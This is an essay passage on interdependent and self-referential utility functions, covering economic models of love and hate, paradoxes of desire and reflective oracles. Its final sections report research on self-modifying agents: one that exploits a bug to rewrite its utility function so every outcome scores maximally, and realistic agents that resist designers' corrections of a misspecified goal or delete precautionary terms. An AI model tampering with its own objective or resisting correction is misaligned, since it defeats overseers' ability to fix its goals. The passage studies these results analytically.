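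If ab = 1, the formula divides by zero. With a = b = 1, Emmy's utility must exceed Ben's by x₁ while Ben's exceeds hers by x₂, which is impossible if either of them eats anything. Other rules have more than one solution. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, give an example in which each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both utilities can then be 0 or both can be 1, so two people who love each other could be happy or unhappy together, and the rules don't determine which.

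Even a unique solution may make no sense. If a = b = 2, the formula gives u₁ = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3, so every plate makes both of them unhappier, although they love spaghetti and each other. The economist David Pearce objected that no plausible process of adjustment leads to such a solution. If Emmy loses a plate, her utility falls by 1, so Ben's falls by 2, so hers falls by another 4, and so on without end, whereas the formula implies that both utilities rise.

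This is why the economists Ray and Vohra require boundedness as well as a unique solution. Boundedness means that, for any fixed actions, if you put large enough utilities into the rules, the largest utility that comes out is smaller than the largest that went in, ignoring signs. They call a system coherent if it is bounded and has exactly one solution for every choice of actions. For Emmy and Ben, boundedness means that a and b both lie strictly between −1 and 1.

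When the rules are nonlinear, there may be no solution even if each person's utility always responds less than one for one to the other's. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example of this. For one pair of actions, each person's rule returns a utility slightly higher than the other's. Both utilities can't be the higher one, so no pair of utilities satisfies both rules.

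Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when such a system gives each person a unique utility function over allocations, and showed that the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices covers the well-behaved cases. For any number of people, one can put the regards in a matrix A and write the rules as u = x + Au. The solution is u = (I − A)⁻¹x, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix I − A has a dominant diagonal if, after a suitable rescaling of the utilities, the absolute values of the weights each person puts on everyone else sum to less than 1.

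For two people, this condition is |ab| < 1. Suppose a is 3 and b is 0.1. Multiplying Ben's utility scale by 5 changes a to 0.6 and b to 0.5, but their product stays at 0.3 and nobody's preferences change. Heifetz and colleagues give the two-person condition as |a| < 1 and |b| < 1, but the choice of scales is arbitrary and their own definition allows this rescaling, so it only requires |ab| < 1.

### Three places for the minus sign

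The results below are original calculations from the two equations, not findings from the economics literature. The calculations start with a = b = 0.5, so Emmy and Ben love each other moderately.

The first way to invert Emmy is to solve the system and then negate her solved function. This gives −(4/3)(x₁ + 0.5·x₂), so Emmy wants both of them to go hungry. Ben's solved function stays the same, so he still wants her to eat, even though eating now makes her unhappy. In terms of her new utility, his solved function follows from the rule u₂ = x₂ − 0.5·u₁. Keeping his preferences over plates the same therefore turns his love for Emmy into hate.

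The second way is to negate Emmy's rule, leave Ben's alone, and then solve. Emmy's rule becomes u₁ = −x₁ − 0.5·u₂, and the solution is

u₁ = −0.8(x₁ + 0.5·x₂)

u₂ = 0.8·x₂ − 0.4·x₁

Emmy ranks outcomes exactly as she did under the first method, since only the positive factor in front of the bracket is different. The factor is smaller because the echoes now alternate in sign, so they sum to 1 − 1/4 + 1/16 − … = 0.8. But Ben now wants Emmy's plate to be empty, because he still loves her and she now hates eating.

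The third way is to negate both rules. Emmy's solved function is then u₁ = (4/3)(−x₁ + 0.5·x₂), so she wants Ben to eat, as she did before the change. She now wants him to be worse off, and eating now makes him worse off. The two reversals cancel, much as they did when Emmy changed her mind about both the forest and the people who agreed with her.

Negating both solved functions is also possible, and makes Emmy and Ben both want everyone to go hungry. This is equivalent to reversing their taste for spaghetti without changing their love for each other. The table shows how each version of Emmy and Ben would rank three uses for a spare plate of spaghetti: Emmy eats it, Ben eats it, or they throw it away.

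| What changes sign | Emmy's ranking, best first | Ben's ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Emmy, Ben, bin | Ben, Emmy, bin |
| Emmy's solved function | bin, Ben, Emmy | Ben, Emmy, bin |
| Emmy's rule | bin, Ben, Emmy | Ben, bin, Emmy |
| Both rules | Ben, bin, Emmy | Emmy, bin, Ben |
| Both solved functions | bin, Ben, Emmy | bin, Emmy, Ben |

If both rules are negative, Emmy and Ben will each urge the other to take the plate. Anyone who didn't know that they hate spaghetti would think they were generous friends.

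Knowing that someone inverted Emmy is therefore enough to predict her ranking in this example, provided that nobody changed Ben's rule, but it isn't enough to predict his. If Ben cares about her welfare, whatever it now consists of, then once he learns about the inversion he will want her to go hungry. If he cares about the things that used to be good for her, or doesn't know about the inversion, he will keep cooking for her.

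Much of this difference disappears if each person can only decide how much they themselves eat. The inverted Emmy then eats nothing in every version, and Ben keeps eating unless his own rule or solved function has also changed sign. His new attitude to her eating doesn't affect how much he eats.

A sign can also come out reversed without any loop. Bergstrom extended his theory to infinitely many people to study benevolence between generations. In a simple chain, each generation cares about its own consumption and, with regard c between 0 and 1, about its children's utility. The first generation's solved function is then x₀ + c·x₁ + c²·x₂ + c³·x₃ and so on, so it wants all its descendants to do well. If someone negates every generation's rule, this becomes −x₀ + c·x₁ − c²·x₂ + c³·x₃ and so on. The first generation now wants to be poor itself, and wants its children to be rich, its grandchildren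 poor, and its great-grandchildren rich. It wants its children rich and its grandchildren poor because it wants its children to be unhappy, and either condition would now make them so.

### When the minus sign does nothing, or leaves no solution

When the feelings are stronger, even Emmy's own ranking may not reverse. Suppose she loves Ben with a = 2 and he hates her with b = −1. The original system gives u₁ = (x₁ + 2x₂)/3. If someone negates Emmy's rule and leaves Ben's alone, the solution is u₁ = x₁ + 2x₂, which is three times her old function, so she ranks every outcome as before. Ben's ranking does change. His utility u₂ was (x₂ − x₁)/3, so he wanted more for himself and less for Emmy. Now u₂ is −x₁ − x₂, and he wants both of them to go hungry.

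In general, negating Emmy's rule changes her solved function from (x₁ + a·x₂)/(1 − ab) to −(x₁ + a·x₂)/(1 + ab). If |ab| is below 1, both denominators are positive, so the minus sign reverses her ranking. If |ab| is above 1, the denominators have opposite signs, which cancels the minus sign and leaves her ranking the same.

On the boundary, one of the two systems has no solution. When a = 1 and b = −1, the original system has the solution u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2. Emmy's negated rule requires the two utilities to add up to −x₁, while Ben's rule requires them to add up to x₂, so no pair of utilities satisfies both if anyone eats. Negation can also make an unsolvable system solvable. When a = b = 1, the original system has no solution if anyone eats, but negating Emmy's rule gives u₁ = −(x₁ + x₂)/2.

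Bergstrom's condition and Ray and Vohra's condition both exclude all these cases. Each condition depends on the size of the regards, not their signs, and negating a rule changes only the signs. So if a two-person system of this form satisfies either condition, it still does when one or both rules are negated, and negating one person's rule always reverses that person's ranking.

Heifetz and colleagues use a weaker condition, which for two people is ab < 1. It limits how strongly Emmy and Ben can love each other or hate each other, but sets no limit if one loves and the other hates. In both odd cases, the original system meets the condition, with ab equal to −2 and −1, and the negated system fails it, with ab equal to 2 and 1.

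We have good reason not to treat the unchanged ranking as a prediction about Emmy. If the negated Emmy gets an extra plate, her utility first falls by 1. Ben hates her, so his rises by 1. She now hates him twice as strongly as he hates her, so hers falls by another 2. Her utility keeps falling, although under the solved function the plate should have raised it by 1. The equations have a solution, but Emmy and Ben wouldn't reach it by responding to each other.

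The original pair is unstable too. If Emmy slightly misjudges Ben's utility, the error changes her own utility, which then changes Ben's by twice the error in the opposite direction. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their condition allows such instability when ab is below −1. They don't consider this a fatal problem, because their account requires people to judge each other's welfare correctly only at equilibrium.

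### Why hate need not make an outcome inefficient

Ray and Vohra studied a large class of games, which they call games of love and hate, where each player's payoff depends on her own action and on other players' payoffs, but not directly on what the others do. They proved that every Nash equilibrium of such a game is Pareto optimal. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which nobody can gain by changing only her own action, and it is Pareto optimal if no other set of actions makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. So even two players who hate each other can't be in equilibrium when another outcome would be better for both.

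The theorem requires coherence for the whole group, and for any smaller group when everyone else's payoffs stay fixed. It also requires each player's payoff to vary continuously with the others' payoffs. The theorem allows love, hate and mixtures of the two, and a player may even love someone at one level of happiness and hate them at another.

Suppose a = b = −0.5, so Emmy and Ben hate each other moderately, and each can eat up to some maximum. Emmy's solved function is (4/3)(x₁ − 0.5·x₂), so she eats as much as she can, and Ben does the same. Each would like the other to eat less, but if both skipped a plate, Emmy would lose 4/3 from her own plate and gain only 2/3 from his, and Ben would fare the same. If the sacrifices were unequal, Emmy would gain only if Ben gave up more than twice as much as she did, and vice versa. Both conditions can't hold at once, so no deal to eat less can benefit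 them both.

Ray and Vohra's general proof starts with a "naively profitable" change, one that would benefit a player if everyone else's payoff stayed the same. In a game of love and hate, a change is profitable after all the players' payoffs have adjusted to one another exactly when it is naively profitable. So at an equilibrium, no player could gain from a change even if everyone else's payoff stayed the same.

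Suppose some alternative actions are better for at least one player and worse for nobody. By assumption, the better payoffs satisfy all the rules at those actions. But if you put the equilibrium payoffs into the rules at those same actions, no player's payoff comes out higher, because nobody has a naively profitable change. With two players, continuity and boundedness then force the graphs of the two rules to cross at a second point, so there are two solutions for the same actions. Coherence allows only one, so the better alternative can't exist.

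With three or more players, there may not be a second solution. Ray and Vohra therefore remove players step by step, holding fixed the payoffs of those removed, until only one remains. This procedure requires coherence in every smaller group. None of the steps depends on whether people's feelings toward each other are positive or negative.

Ray and Vohra illustrate the need for boundedness with two enemies, Hatfield and McCoy, who each enjoy drinking up to one unit of whiskey. Each has a regard of −2 for the other, so Hatfield's solved utility function is (−x₁ + 2x₂)/3, where x₁ is his whiskey and x₂ is McCoy's. More whiskey for Hatfield lowers his own utility, because the feedback between the two men's utilities is strong enough to reverse its direct effect. The same is true of McCoy, so both abstain and get 0, although each would get 1/3 if both drank their full unit. The equilibrium is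 inefficient, but each has a naively profitable change, because he would gain by drinking if the other's utility stayed at 0.

The prisoner's dilemma has an inefficient equilibrium, so it can't be a game of love and hate. You can write it so that each player's payoff depends on the other's, but Ray and Vohra show that any such version violates either coherence or continuity. They don't claim that equilibria are usually efficient, or that games of love and hate are common. In many real conflicts, people care what others do, not just how happy they are.

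When |ab| is below 1, the theorem also covers the inverted versions of Emmy and Ben, since negating rules doesn't change |ab|. If someone negates both rules when a = b = 0.5, each chooses to eat nothing. This is Pareto optimal by their new standards. Making both eat a plate would lower each one's utility by 2/3, and making only one eat would raise the other's utility but lower the eater's. Pareto optimality doesn't make the result good by anyone else's standards, or by the ones Emmy and Ben had before.

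Heifetz and colleagues extended the result using their weaker condition, non-reinforcing mutual affection. Suppose some people misjudge each other's utilities, and each then works out her own utility from these mistaken judgements. The condition requires that at least one person's result doesn't reinforce the mistake about her. For example, everyone may believe that Emmy is happier than she is, but the utility she works out from the others' supposed happiness is lower than the utility they attribute to her.

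They define an affective equilibrium as a set of actions and utilities in which everyone chooses her best action while taking other people's utilities as given, and all the utilities turn out to be correct. Under their condition, every affective equilibrium is Pareto optimal, even if the rules have no solution for some other actions. They require the rules to be differentiable, but they don't need Ray and Vohra's boundedness. So the theorem applies to the pair with a = 2 and b = −1, but not after someone negates Emmy's rule.

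The result also depends on Emmy and Ben having separate supplies of food. In one example, they share a fixed amount, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their own share plus their regard for the other multiplied by the other's utility. When both regards are 0.5 and neither person can trade, moving a little food to Ben would make both happier if Emmy has 80 per cent, but no transfer would do so if she has 60 per cent. Negating both utility rules makes every division Pareto optimal, because any transfer then makes the giver happier and the recipient less happy.

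### Types that respond to other types

A type system for preferences that refer to other people's preferences would distinguish Emmy's rule from her solved function, because the two take different inputs. It would also catch a goal that is missing its reference to "me". It wouldn't show that the rules have a solution, since that depends on the values of a and b.

Game theorists use the word "type" for a description of what a player is like, which can include how she responds to other types. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, describes each player by a single number r between −1 and 1, positive for altruists and negative for spiteful players. With two players who receive amounts of money m₁ and m₂, player 1 maximises

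v₁ = m₁ + w·m₂, where w = (r₁ + λ·r₂)/(1 + λ)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much Emmy's regard for Ben depends on how kind he is. Her regard therefore depends on his, but the formula isn't circular because it uses his fixed number r₂ and his money, not the total v₂ that he is trying to maximise.

Levine estimated these numbers from the ultimatum game, in which one player demands part of 10 dollars and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. In experiments in four countries, 28 per cent of first players demanded about 5 dollars, 52 per cent about 6, and 20 per cent about 7 or more. Second players accepted all of the lowest demands but only 65 per cent of the highest. A model with λ = 0 couldn't explain both the demands and the rejections. Ordinary players would have to be quite spiteful to reject so many demands for 7 dollars, but players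 that spiteful would have demanded 7 dollars themselves instead of 6.

Levine settled on λ = 0.45, with r = −0.9 for the spiteful fifth of players and −0.22 for the middle group. He took the altruists' value, r = 0.29, from the last move of another experiment, in which players took turns to grab or pass a growing sum. He then used the same numbers to predict the earlier moves. Under his model, players lost an average of about 1.5 cents per game by not making the best choices, compared with 14.5 cents under a model of purely selfish players. This is decent evidence for his model, although many different numbers fitted the ultimatum data about equally well.

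Levine's model has no fully negated player. Negating v₁ gives −m₁ − w·m₂, but every type in the model puts a weight of 1 on her own money, and no permitted rescaling turns −1 into 1. The difference would show in an experiment. All of Levine's types accept an even split, because none of them minds the other player's dollar as much as she values her own. An inverted altruist paired with an ordinary altruist would reject it, since she would rather both had nothing. The model also doesn't specify how other players feel about her, because she has no r for them to respond to.

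Levine's model does allow r to change sign. Suppose Emmy and Ben are both altruists with r = 0.29, so each puts a weight of 0.29 on the other's money. If Emmy's r becomes −0.29, she still wants money for herself, but her weight on Ben's money falls to −0.11 rather than −0.29, because she still gives him some credit for being kind. His weight on her money falls to 0.11, although his own r is the same. If his r also changes sign, both weights become −0.29.

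Gul and Pesendorfer (2016), in *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, offer a more general framework that comes closer to a type system. Their behavioural types consist of a person's observable characteristics and her personality. They construct a canonical space of such types and give a condition, somewhat like a type checker, that identifies which collections of types are equivalent to parts of that space.

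We can think of a personality as a list of the preferences a person would have toward each type of person they might meet. Negating Emmy's personality would reverse her preferences in every entry. If the model allows those reversed preferences, she becomes another type. Ben's list must also have an entry for that type, and it may differ from his entry for the old Emmy. So even if his whole list stays the same, he may want something different for her after the negation.

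Gul and Pesendorfer also use their framework to distinguish true generosity from strategic generosity, which is only a means to something else. After both rules change sign, Emmy offers Ben her spaghetti because he will hate eating it, so her offer is neither true generosity nor a way to get something back from him.

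## A goal that refers to itself

When Emmy and Ben cared about each other, her goal referred back to her through his. A goal can also refer to itself directly, because an agent that is part of the world can want things about its own wants. Emmy might want to do well by the goals she has now, to do well by whatever goals she has later, or simply to get what she wants. Inverting her utility function has a different effect in each case.

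### A copy, a pointer and a wish to succeed

Suppose a function F gives a world 1 if the forest survives and 0 if it doesn't. Emmy's goal can contain a frozen copy of F, which later changes to Emmy don't alter. If she wants the world to score highly by F, negating her goal makes her want a low score, so she wants the forest gone. This works because the copy doesn't refer back to her goal. Someone could still make a mistake by negating every function in Emmy's head, because that negates both the copy and the goal that contains it. The two negations cancel, and she goes on protecting the forest.

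Emmy's goal can instead contain a pointer, which picks out whatever function she holds without spelling it out. This matches the descriptive reading of "my values", while a copy matches the fixed reading. If all she wants is for the world to score highly by the function she holds now, her function U only has to satisfy U(w) = U(w) for every world w. Every function does, so the goal doesn't determine what she values. Negating it gives U(w) = −U(w), so every world scores 0 and she is indifferent between them. The inverted rule about people who share one's values took the same form once the forest was left out. A pointer to the function she will hold later isn't circular, but it may give her a reason to change that function.

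Emmy can also want her desires to be satisfied, whatever they are. If satisfaction is a yes-or-no matter, as people usually treat it, negating this desire can make it impossible to say consistently whether she gets what she wants. Philosophers call this the paradox of desire and have studied it mostly as a problem for theories of welfare, which try to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it.

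### Wanting one's life to go badly

According to the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. In the simplest version, each desire adds its intensity to your welfare if it is satisfied and subtracts it if it is frustrated. A desire counts only if you want the thing for its own sake.

Bradley (2007), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, imagined a man, Epimenides, with two desires. His desire for an apple has intensity 5 and is not satisfied, which contributes −5 to his welfare. His desire for his life to go badly has intensity 10. If this second desire is satisfied, his welfare is −5 + 10 = 5, so his life goes well and the desire is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, his welfare is −5 − 10 = −15, so his life goes badly and the desire is satisfied.

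The contradiction arises only if his life is close to the line between good and bad. If missing the apple had lowered his welfare by 15, his total welfare would be −15 + 10 = −5. His life would then go badly, as he wished, without contradiction.

In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) gives a simpler case of a person whose only desire is to be badly off. If he gets what he wants, he is well off, so he doesn't get it. If he doesn't get what he wants, he is badly off, so he does. Negating the desire of a person who wants only to be well off produces this case. The original desire has the opposite problem, as the table shows.

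| Her only desire | If it is satisfied | If it is frustrated | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| That her life go well | Her life goes well, as she wanted | Her life goes badly, contrary to her wish | Two |
| That her life go badly | Her life goes well, contrary to her wish | Her life goes badly, as she wanted | None |

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, compares these two people to two sentences. The liar sentence, "This sentence is false," can't consistently be either true or false. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true," can consistently be either, and nothing decides which. So before the flip there is no fact about how well off she is unless something outside her desire provides one, and after the flip there is a contradiction.

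This can happen even when no single desire refers to itself. In one of Bradley's examples, a person lives for two days and has one desire on each. On Tuesday he wants Wednesday to go badly, and on Wednesday he wants Tuesday to have gone well. If Tuesday goes well, he must have got his Tuesday wish, so Wednesday goes badly. But then he doesn't get his Wednesday wish, so Tuesday didn't go well. If Tuesday goes badly instead, the same steps imply that it went well.

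Skow describes a pair of people with the same structure. If Emmy's only desire is that Ben be well off, and Ben's only desire is that Emmy be badly off, the desire-satisfaction theory gives no consistent answer about how either of them is doing. Flipping just one desire, Emmy's or Ben's, removes the contradiction, but flipping both does not. There is no consistent answer when the loop contains an odd number of desires that someone be badly off, and there are two when the number is even.

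### Can anyone have such a desire?

Heathwood defends the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare by arguing that the paradox arises whatever theory of welfare we hold. Suppose someone's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied. That desire is satisfied if and only if it isn't. "These paradoxes of desire are everyone's paradoxes," he writes, and a solution to them will also solve the paradoxes about welfare. He suggests two possible solutions, that nobody can have just one desire or that the contradiction itself proves nobody can have this desire.

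Bradley replies that the two cases differ. Someone who believes that welfare consists of pleasure can describe Epimenides without contradiction, by checking how much pleasure he gets. The contradiction appears only if his welfare depends on whether he gets what he wants, so the desire-satisfaction theory has to say that an ordinary-looking wish is impossible. The reply seems right, but it shows only that the theory has a drawback. Other theories have the same drawback if they make welfare depend on whether the things a person believes, or takes pleasure in, are true. For example, someone who holds that true beliefs are good for us has trouble with a person who believes that his life is going badly.

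Bradley thinks several other ways out of the paradox fail. Counting only desires that aren't about other desires would be arbitrary if done just to avoid the paradox, since a smoker who wants to be rid of her craving seems better off when she loses it. Ignoring desires about one's whole life doesn't help with the man who lives for two days, because he has none. Counting only desires for things worth wanting also fails, because a man who has done something terrible might want to suffer for it, and we might think better of him for that.

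Skow considers a more principled reason to say that nobody can have a desire that this very desire not be satisfied. If wanting something means being disposed to bring it about, a desire has to divide possible worlds into those the person wants and those they don't. This desire can't do so consistently. Someone could sincerely claim to have it, perhaps after paying a hypnotist to implant it, and be wrong.

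His peanut example shows why this is hard to accept for the wish to be badly off. Suppose Emmy is eating peanuts. She wants them with intensity 20 and wants to be badly off with intensity 10. She gets the peanuts but is not badly off, so her welfare is 20 − 10 = 10 and there is no contradiction. As she eats, her appetite fades. Once her desire for peanuts drops below intensity 10, her two desires become inconsistent, so she must suddenly stop wanting to be badly off, although from her point of view only her desire for peanuts has changed.

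A different proposal makes welfare depend on what people judge to be good for them. Davies (2023) argues in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* that this view avoids Epimenides's problem if the judgements must be coherent, because it is incoherent to judge it good for you that something is bad for you. But Davies found another paradox for the view. In the example, Pythagoras dislikes the number ten. One of his judgements about his own good concerns their number: he thinks he benefits if fewer than ten of them are ever satisfied. Exactly nine of his other judgements are satisfied. If this one is satisfied too, the total is ten, so it isn't satisfied. If it isn't satisfied, the total is nine, so it is. His judgement isn't incoherent in the way described above, so the coherence requirement doesn't obviously exclude it.

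### Satisfaction by degrees

In his own solution, Skow accepts that people can want to be badly off, but denies that every desire is either fully satisfied or not satisfied at all. He measures satisfaction on a scale from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. A desire's contribution to welfare is its intensity multiplied by its degree of satisfaction.

In his main example, a person's other desires contribute −6, and he also wants to be badly off with intensity 10. Suppose that welfare can range from −M to M. In the simplest version, the wish to be badly off is completely satisfied at −M and completely frustrated at M, and its degree falls in a straight line between them. The degree at welfare W is therefore −W/M, and W has to satisfy

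W = −6 + 10 × (−W/M), which gives W = −6M/(M + 10)

If M is 20, for instance, his welfare is −4. His wish is satisfied to degree 0.2, which adds 2 to the −6 from everything else. He is badly off, though slightly less so than without the wish.

The equation has a solution whenever the right-hand side falls continuously as welfare rises, even if it doesn't fall in a straight line. With yes-or-no satisfaction, the right-hand side jumps from 4 to −16 when welfare reaches zero, so the two sides are never equal.

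But consistency alone doesn't determine how badly off he is. Suppose the wish is completely satisfied at any welfare of −m or below and completely frustrated at m or above, with satisfaction changing linearly in between. His welfare is then −6m/(m + 10). If m is 90, this is −5.4, and if m is 1, it is about −0.55. Any continuous curve that crosses zero at zero welfare gives an answer between −6 and 0, so he is badly off in every case. But we can't tell which curve to use from the words "I want my life to go badly". Skow accepts that a desire's content doesn't determine how its satisfaction varies, and he offers no general theory of what does.

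It is also odd that the man's desire is satisfied only to degree 0.2 when his welfare is −4, since his life is then going badly, as he wanted. Skow has to say that the man doesn't simply want his welfare to be below zero, which −4 would satisfy as fully as −20. He says that nobody can have such a "sharp cut-off" desire. Some people may feel sure that they have had one, but Skow doubts that we can discover by reflection how the satisfaction of our desires varies. How satisfied people feel is no guide either, since they can get what they want without knowing it.

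Like the move he criticised earlier, this one declares a desire impossible in order to save a theory, but it excludes far fewer desires. For readers who insist that a desire is either satisfied or not, he suggests letting welfare depend on how close the desire comes to being satisfied. But someone with a welfare of −4 who wishes for negative welfare already has it, so closeness would also have to include how far below zero that person's welfare is.

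Pythagoras is a harder test for Skow's proposal. Davies doesn't discuss the proposal, but we can apply it by letting judgements count towards the total by degrees from 0 to 1. Suppose the last judgement is fully satisfied if the total is 9 and not at all if it is 10. If its degree is s, the total is 9 + s, and s has to equal 1 − s, so s is 1/2 and the total is 9.5. But 9.5 is fewer than ten, which is all Pythagoras asked for. An intermediate degree seems reasonable for a wish to be badly off, because being badly off comes in degrees. It is much less natural for "fewer than ten", which by definition has a sharp cut-off. Skow would probably have to say that Pythagoras can't have this attitude either.

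### Why the answer is one half

The equation for Pythagoras, s = 1 − s, describes the simplest goal that negates itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negation of U is 1 − U, which reverses the order and stays on the scale. An agent whose only goal is that this goal not be met therefore needs U = 1 − U. If U can only be 0 or 1, the equation has no solution, because either value would make 0 equal 1. If U can be any number from 0 to 1, the only solution is U = 1/2.

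The number 1/2 is just the middle of the scale. In Skow's version, where the scale runs from −1 to 1, a person whose only wish is to be badly off has that wish satisfied to degree 0, and her welfare is also 0. If we write the negation as b − U, the solution is b/2. Adding a constant to an ordinary utility function doesn't change what the agent does, but in a definition that refers to itself, the constant determines the solution.

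The solution shows that the goal isn't contradictory. But if U(w) = 1 − U(w) holds for every world w, then every world has utility 1/2. The agent doesn't prefer any world to another, so none of her actions is better or worse than the rest.

Emmy has preferences again if her goal includes something besides itself. Suppose half of her goal is that the forest survives, and the other half is that her whole goal is met. Let F be 1 if the forest survives and 0 if it doesn't. The table, an original calculation, shows her utility after someone negates either the self-referential half or the whole goal.

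| Emmy's rule | U if the forest survives | U if it doesn't | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = ½F + ½U | 1 | 0 | forest to survive |
| U = ½F + ½(1 − U) | 2/3 | 1/3 | forest to survive |
| U = 1 − (½F + ½U) | 1/3 | 2/3 | forest gone |

If Emmy wants her whole goal not to be met, the two values are closer together, but their difference has the same sign. Since a utility function's scale is arbitrary, this wish doesn't change any of her choices, including choices between gambles. Negating the whole goal does reverse her choices, because it also changes the sign of the value she places on the forest.

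### Randomising instead of splitting the difference

One half can also be a probability, in which case each answer is still a definite yes or no. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this to let agents reason about a world that contains agents like themselves.

Ordinary programs can't always do this. In the game of Matching Pennies, each of two players chooses heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ, so the game is zero-sum. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If the second predicts that the first will choose heads, it chooses tails. But the first predicts that too, so it chooses tails instead. If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

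In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query for answers it might not be able to compute. Fallenstein and colleagues define an oracle that takes a machine M, which returns 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle returns 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. M may itself use the oracle, and an oracle that meets these conditions for all such machines is called reflective. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist.

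One example is a machine that works like the liar sentence. It queries the oracle about itself with p = 0.5 and returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returned 1, the machine would always return 0, and the oracle would be wrong. The oracle would also be wrong if it always returned 0. But if the oracle returns each answer half the time, the machine returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, which is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random.

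Removing the negation gives a machine that repeats the oracle's answer. The oracle is then consistent whether it always returns 1, always returns 0, or returns each half the time. As with the two people who each had only one desire, the version without negation has too many answers, but here the negated version has one answer instead of none.

That answer still depends on the query, because the liar machine returns 1 with whatever probability p it uses to query the oracle. If it uses p = 0.7 instead, the only consistent solution is for the oracle to return 1 with probability 0.3, so that the machine returns 1 with probability 0.7.

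Agents can make decisions by asking such an oracle, in effect, which of two actions has the higher expected utility. If the actions are tied, the oracle can choose at random. In Matching Pennies, this leads each player to choose heads half the time. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues showed that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play.

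But this doesn't resolve the paradox about Epimenides. On each run, the liar machine returns the opposite of the oracle's answer. Only their long-run frequencies agree, which is enough because the oracle only has to be right about a probability. Epimenides has one life, and saying that it goes badly with probability one half doesn't settle whether he got his wish.

Reflective oracles may also be hard to find in practice. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some are limit-computable, which means that a program can approach their answers by successive approximation, but it is hard to justify assuming that all the players use the same oracle.

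### Offering Emmy a flip

An agent that can change its own utility function has to value futures in which its function is different. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied three ways of doing this. In their model, the agent chooses an action at each step and can also choose the utility function that it will use from the next step on. Here is how each kind of agent values the future:

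- A hedonistic agent uses the function that it will hold at the time. Its goal contains a pointer.
- An ignorant agent uses its present function, and doesn't take into account that a change of function will change what it does later.
- A realistic agent uses its present function and correctly predicts how its future self will act. It treats its present function as a frozen copy.

Suppose Emmy can choose between an outcome worth +2 to her and one worth −10, and someone offers to flip the sign of her utility function before she chooses. (The offer and its numbers are not from the paper.) If she declines, she will choose the first outcome. If she accepts, the first outcome will be worth −2 to her and the second will be worth +10, so she will choose the second.

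| How Emmy values the future | Value of declining | Value of accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 2 | −10 | declines |
| Ignorant | 2 | 2 | indifferent |
| Hedonistic | 2 | 10 | accepts |

Realistic Emmy sees that the flip would make her choose what she now considers a disaster. Hedonistic Emmy sees the same thing, but she judges it by the function she will have after the flip, which scores it at 10. Ignorant Emmy believes she will choose the first outcome either way, so she is indifferent to the flip. If she accepts it, her belief will turn out to be false.

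Hedonistic Emmy's decision depends on where zero is on the utility scale. If we add 5 to both utilities, the outcomes are worth 7 and −5, and their order is the same. She now compares 7 with 5 and declines. Adding 4 would give her a tie. The constant doesn't represent anything she wants, but it can change her decision because she compares numbers from two different utility functions. Everitt and colleagues require every utility function to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the flip changes u to 1 − u, so the best available outcome is worth 1 before and after, and hedonistic Emmy is indifferent.

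She wouldn't be indifferent if she could choose any function she liked. Everitt and colleagues proved that a hedonistic agent does best by adopting a function that assigns 1 to everything. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function in this way, after which it has no reason to win. Negating the pointer itself would give an agent that wants to score as badly as possible by the function it will hold. This agent would adopt a function that assigns 0 to everything, and would then have no reason to win or to lose. Both functions value all outcomes equally, so neither represents any preference.

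Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal plan will modify itself only in ways that keep its actions optimal by its original function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier version of this result, for agents that modify themselves only if they expect a strict improvement. The later theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. It allows changes that don't lower expected utility by the original function, which might include deleting a decoy term that designers had added as a precaution against sign errors. A realistic agent would also accept some flips. If someone offered Emmy a reward worth 15 for a flip, she would compare −10 + 15 = 5 with 2 and accept.

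If someone flips realistic Emmy against her will, she will judge by −U, and an offer to flip her back will look bad to her because staying as she is gets her 10 by −U and going back gets her −2. So U and −U are both reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with either function will choose to keep it. Everitt and colleagues raise the general problem that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function.

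The theorem assumes that utility functions ignore self-modification, so it doesn't apply if Emmy also cares which goals she has. Suppose U gives her an extra 15 if she ends up with any function other than U. Accepting the flip is then worth −10 + 15 = 5 by her present function, compared with 2 for declining, so she accepts even without a reward. Once she holds −U, the extra 15 counts as a loss. Keeping −U is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and returning to U is worth −2, so she returns. If she expects each change to be the last, she will accept every offer to flip her, and neither U nor −U is reflectively consistent.

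## Revenge: which parts of an agent a flip leaves alone

Flipping Emmy's utility function changes what she wants, but it needn't change how she makes decisions, and some of her behaviour may come from the way she decides rather than from what she wants. Revenge is a good test case because people can take revenge for its own sake or because a reputation for it deters enemies.

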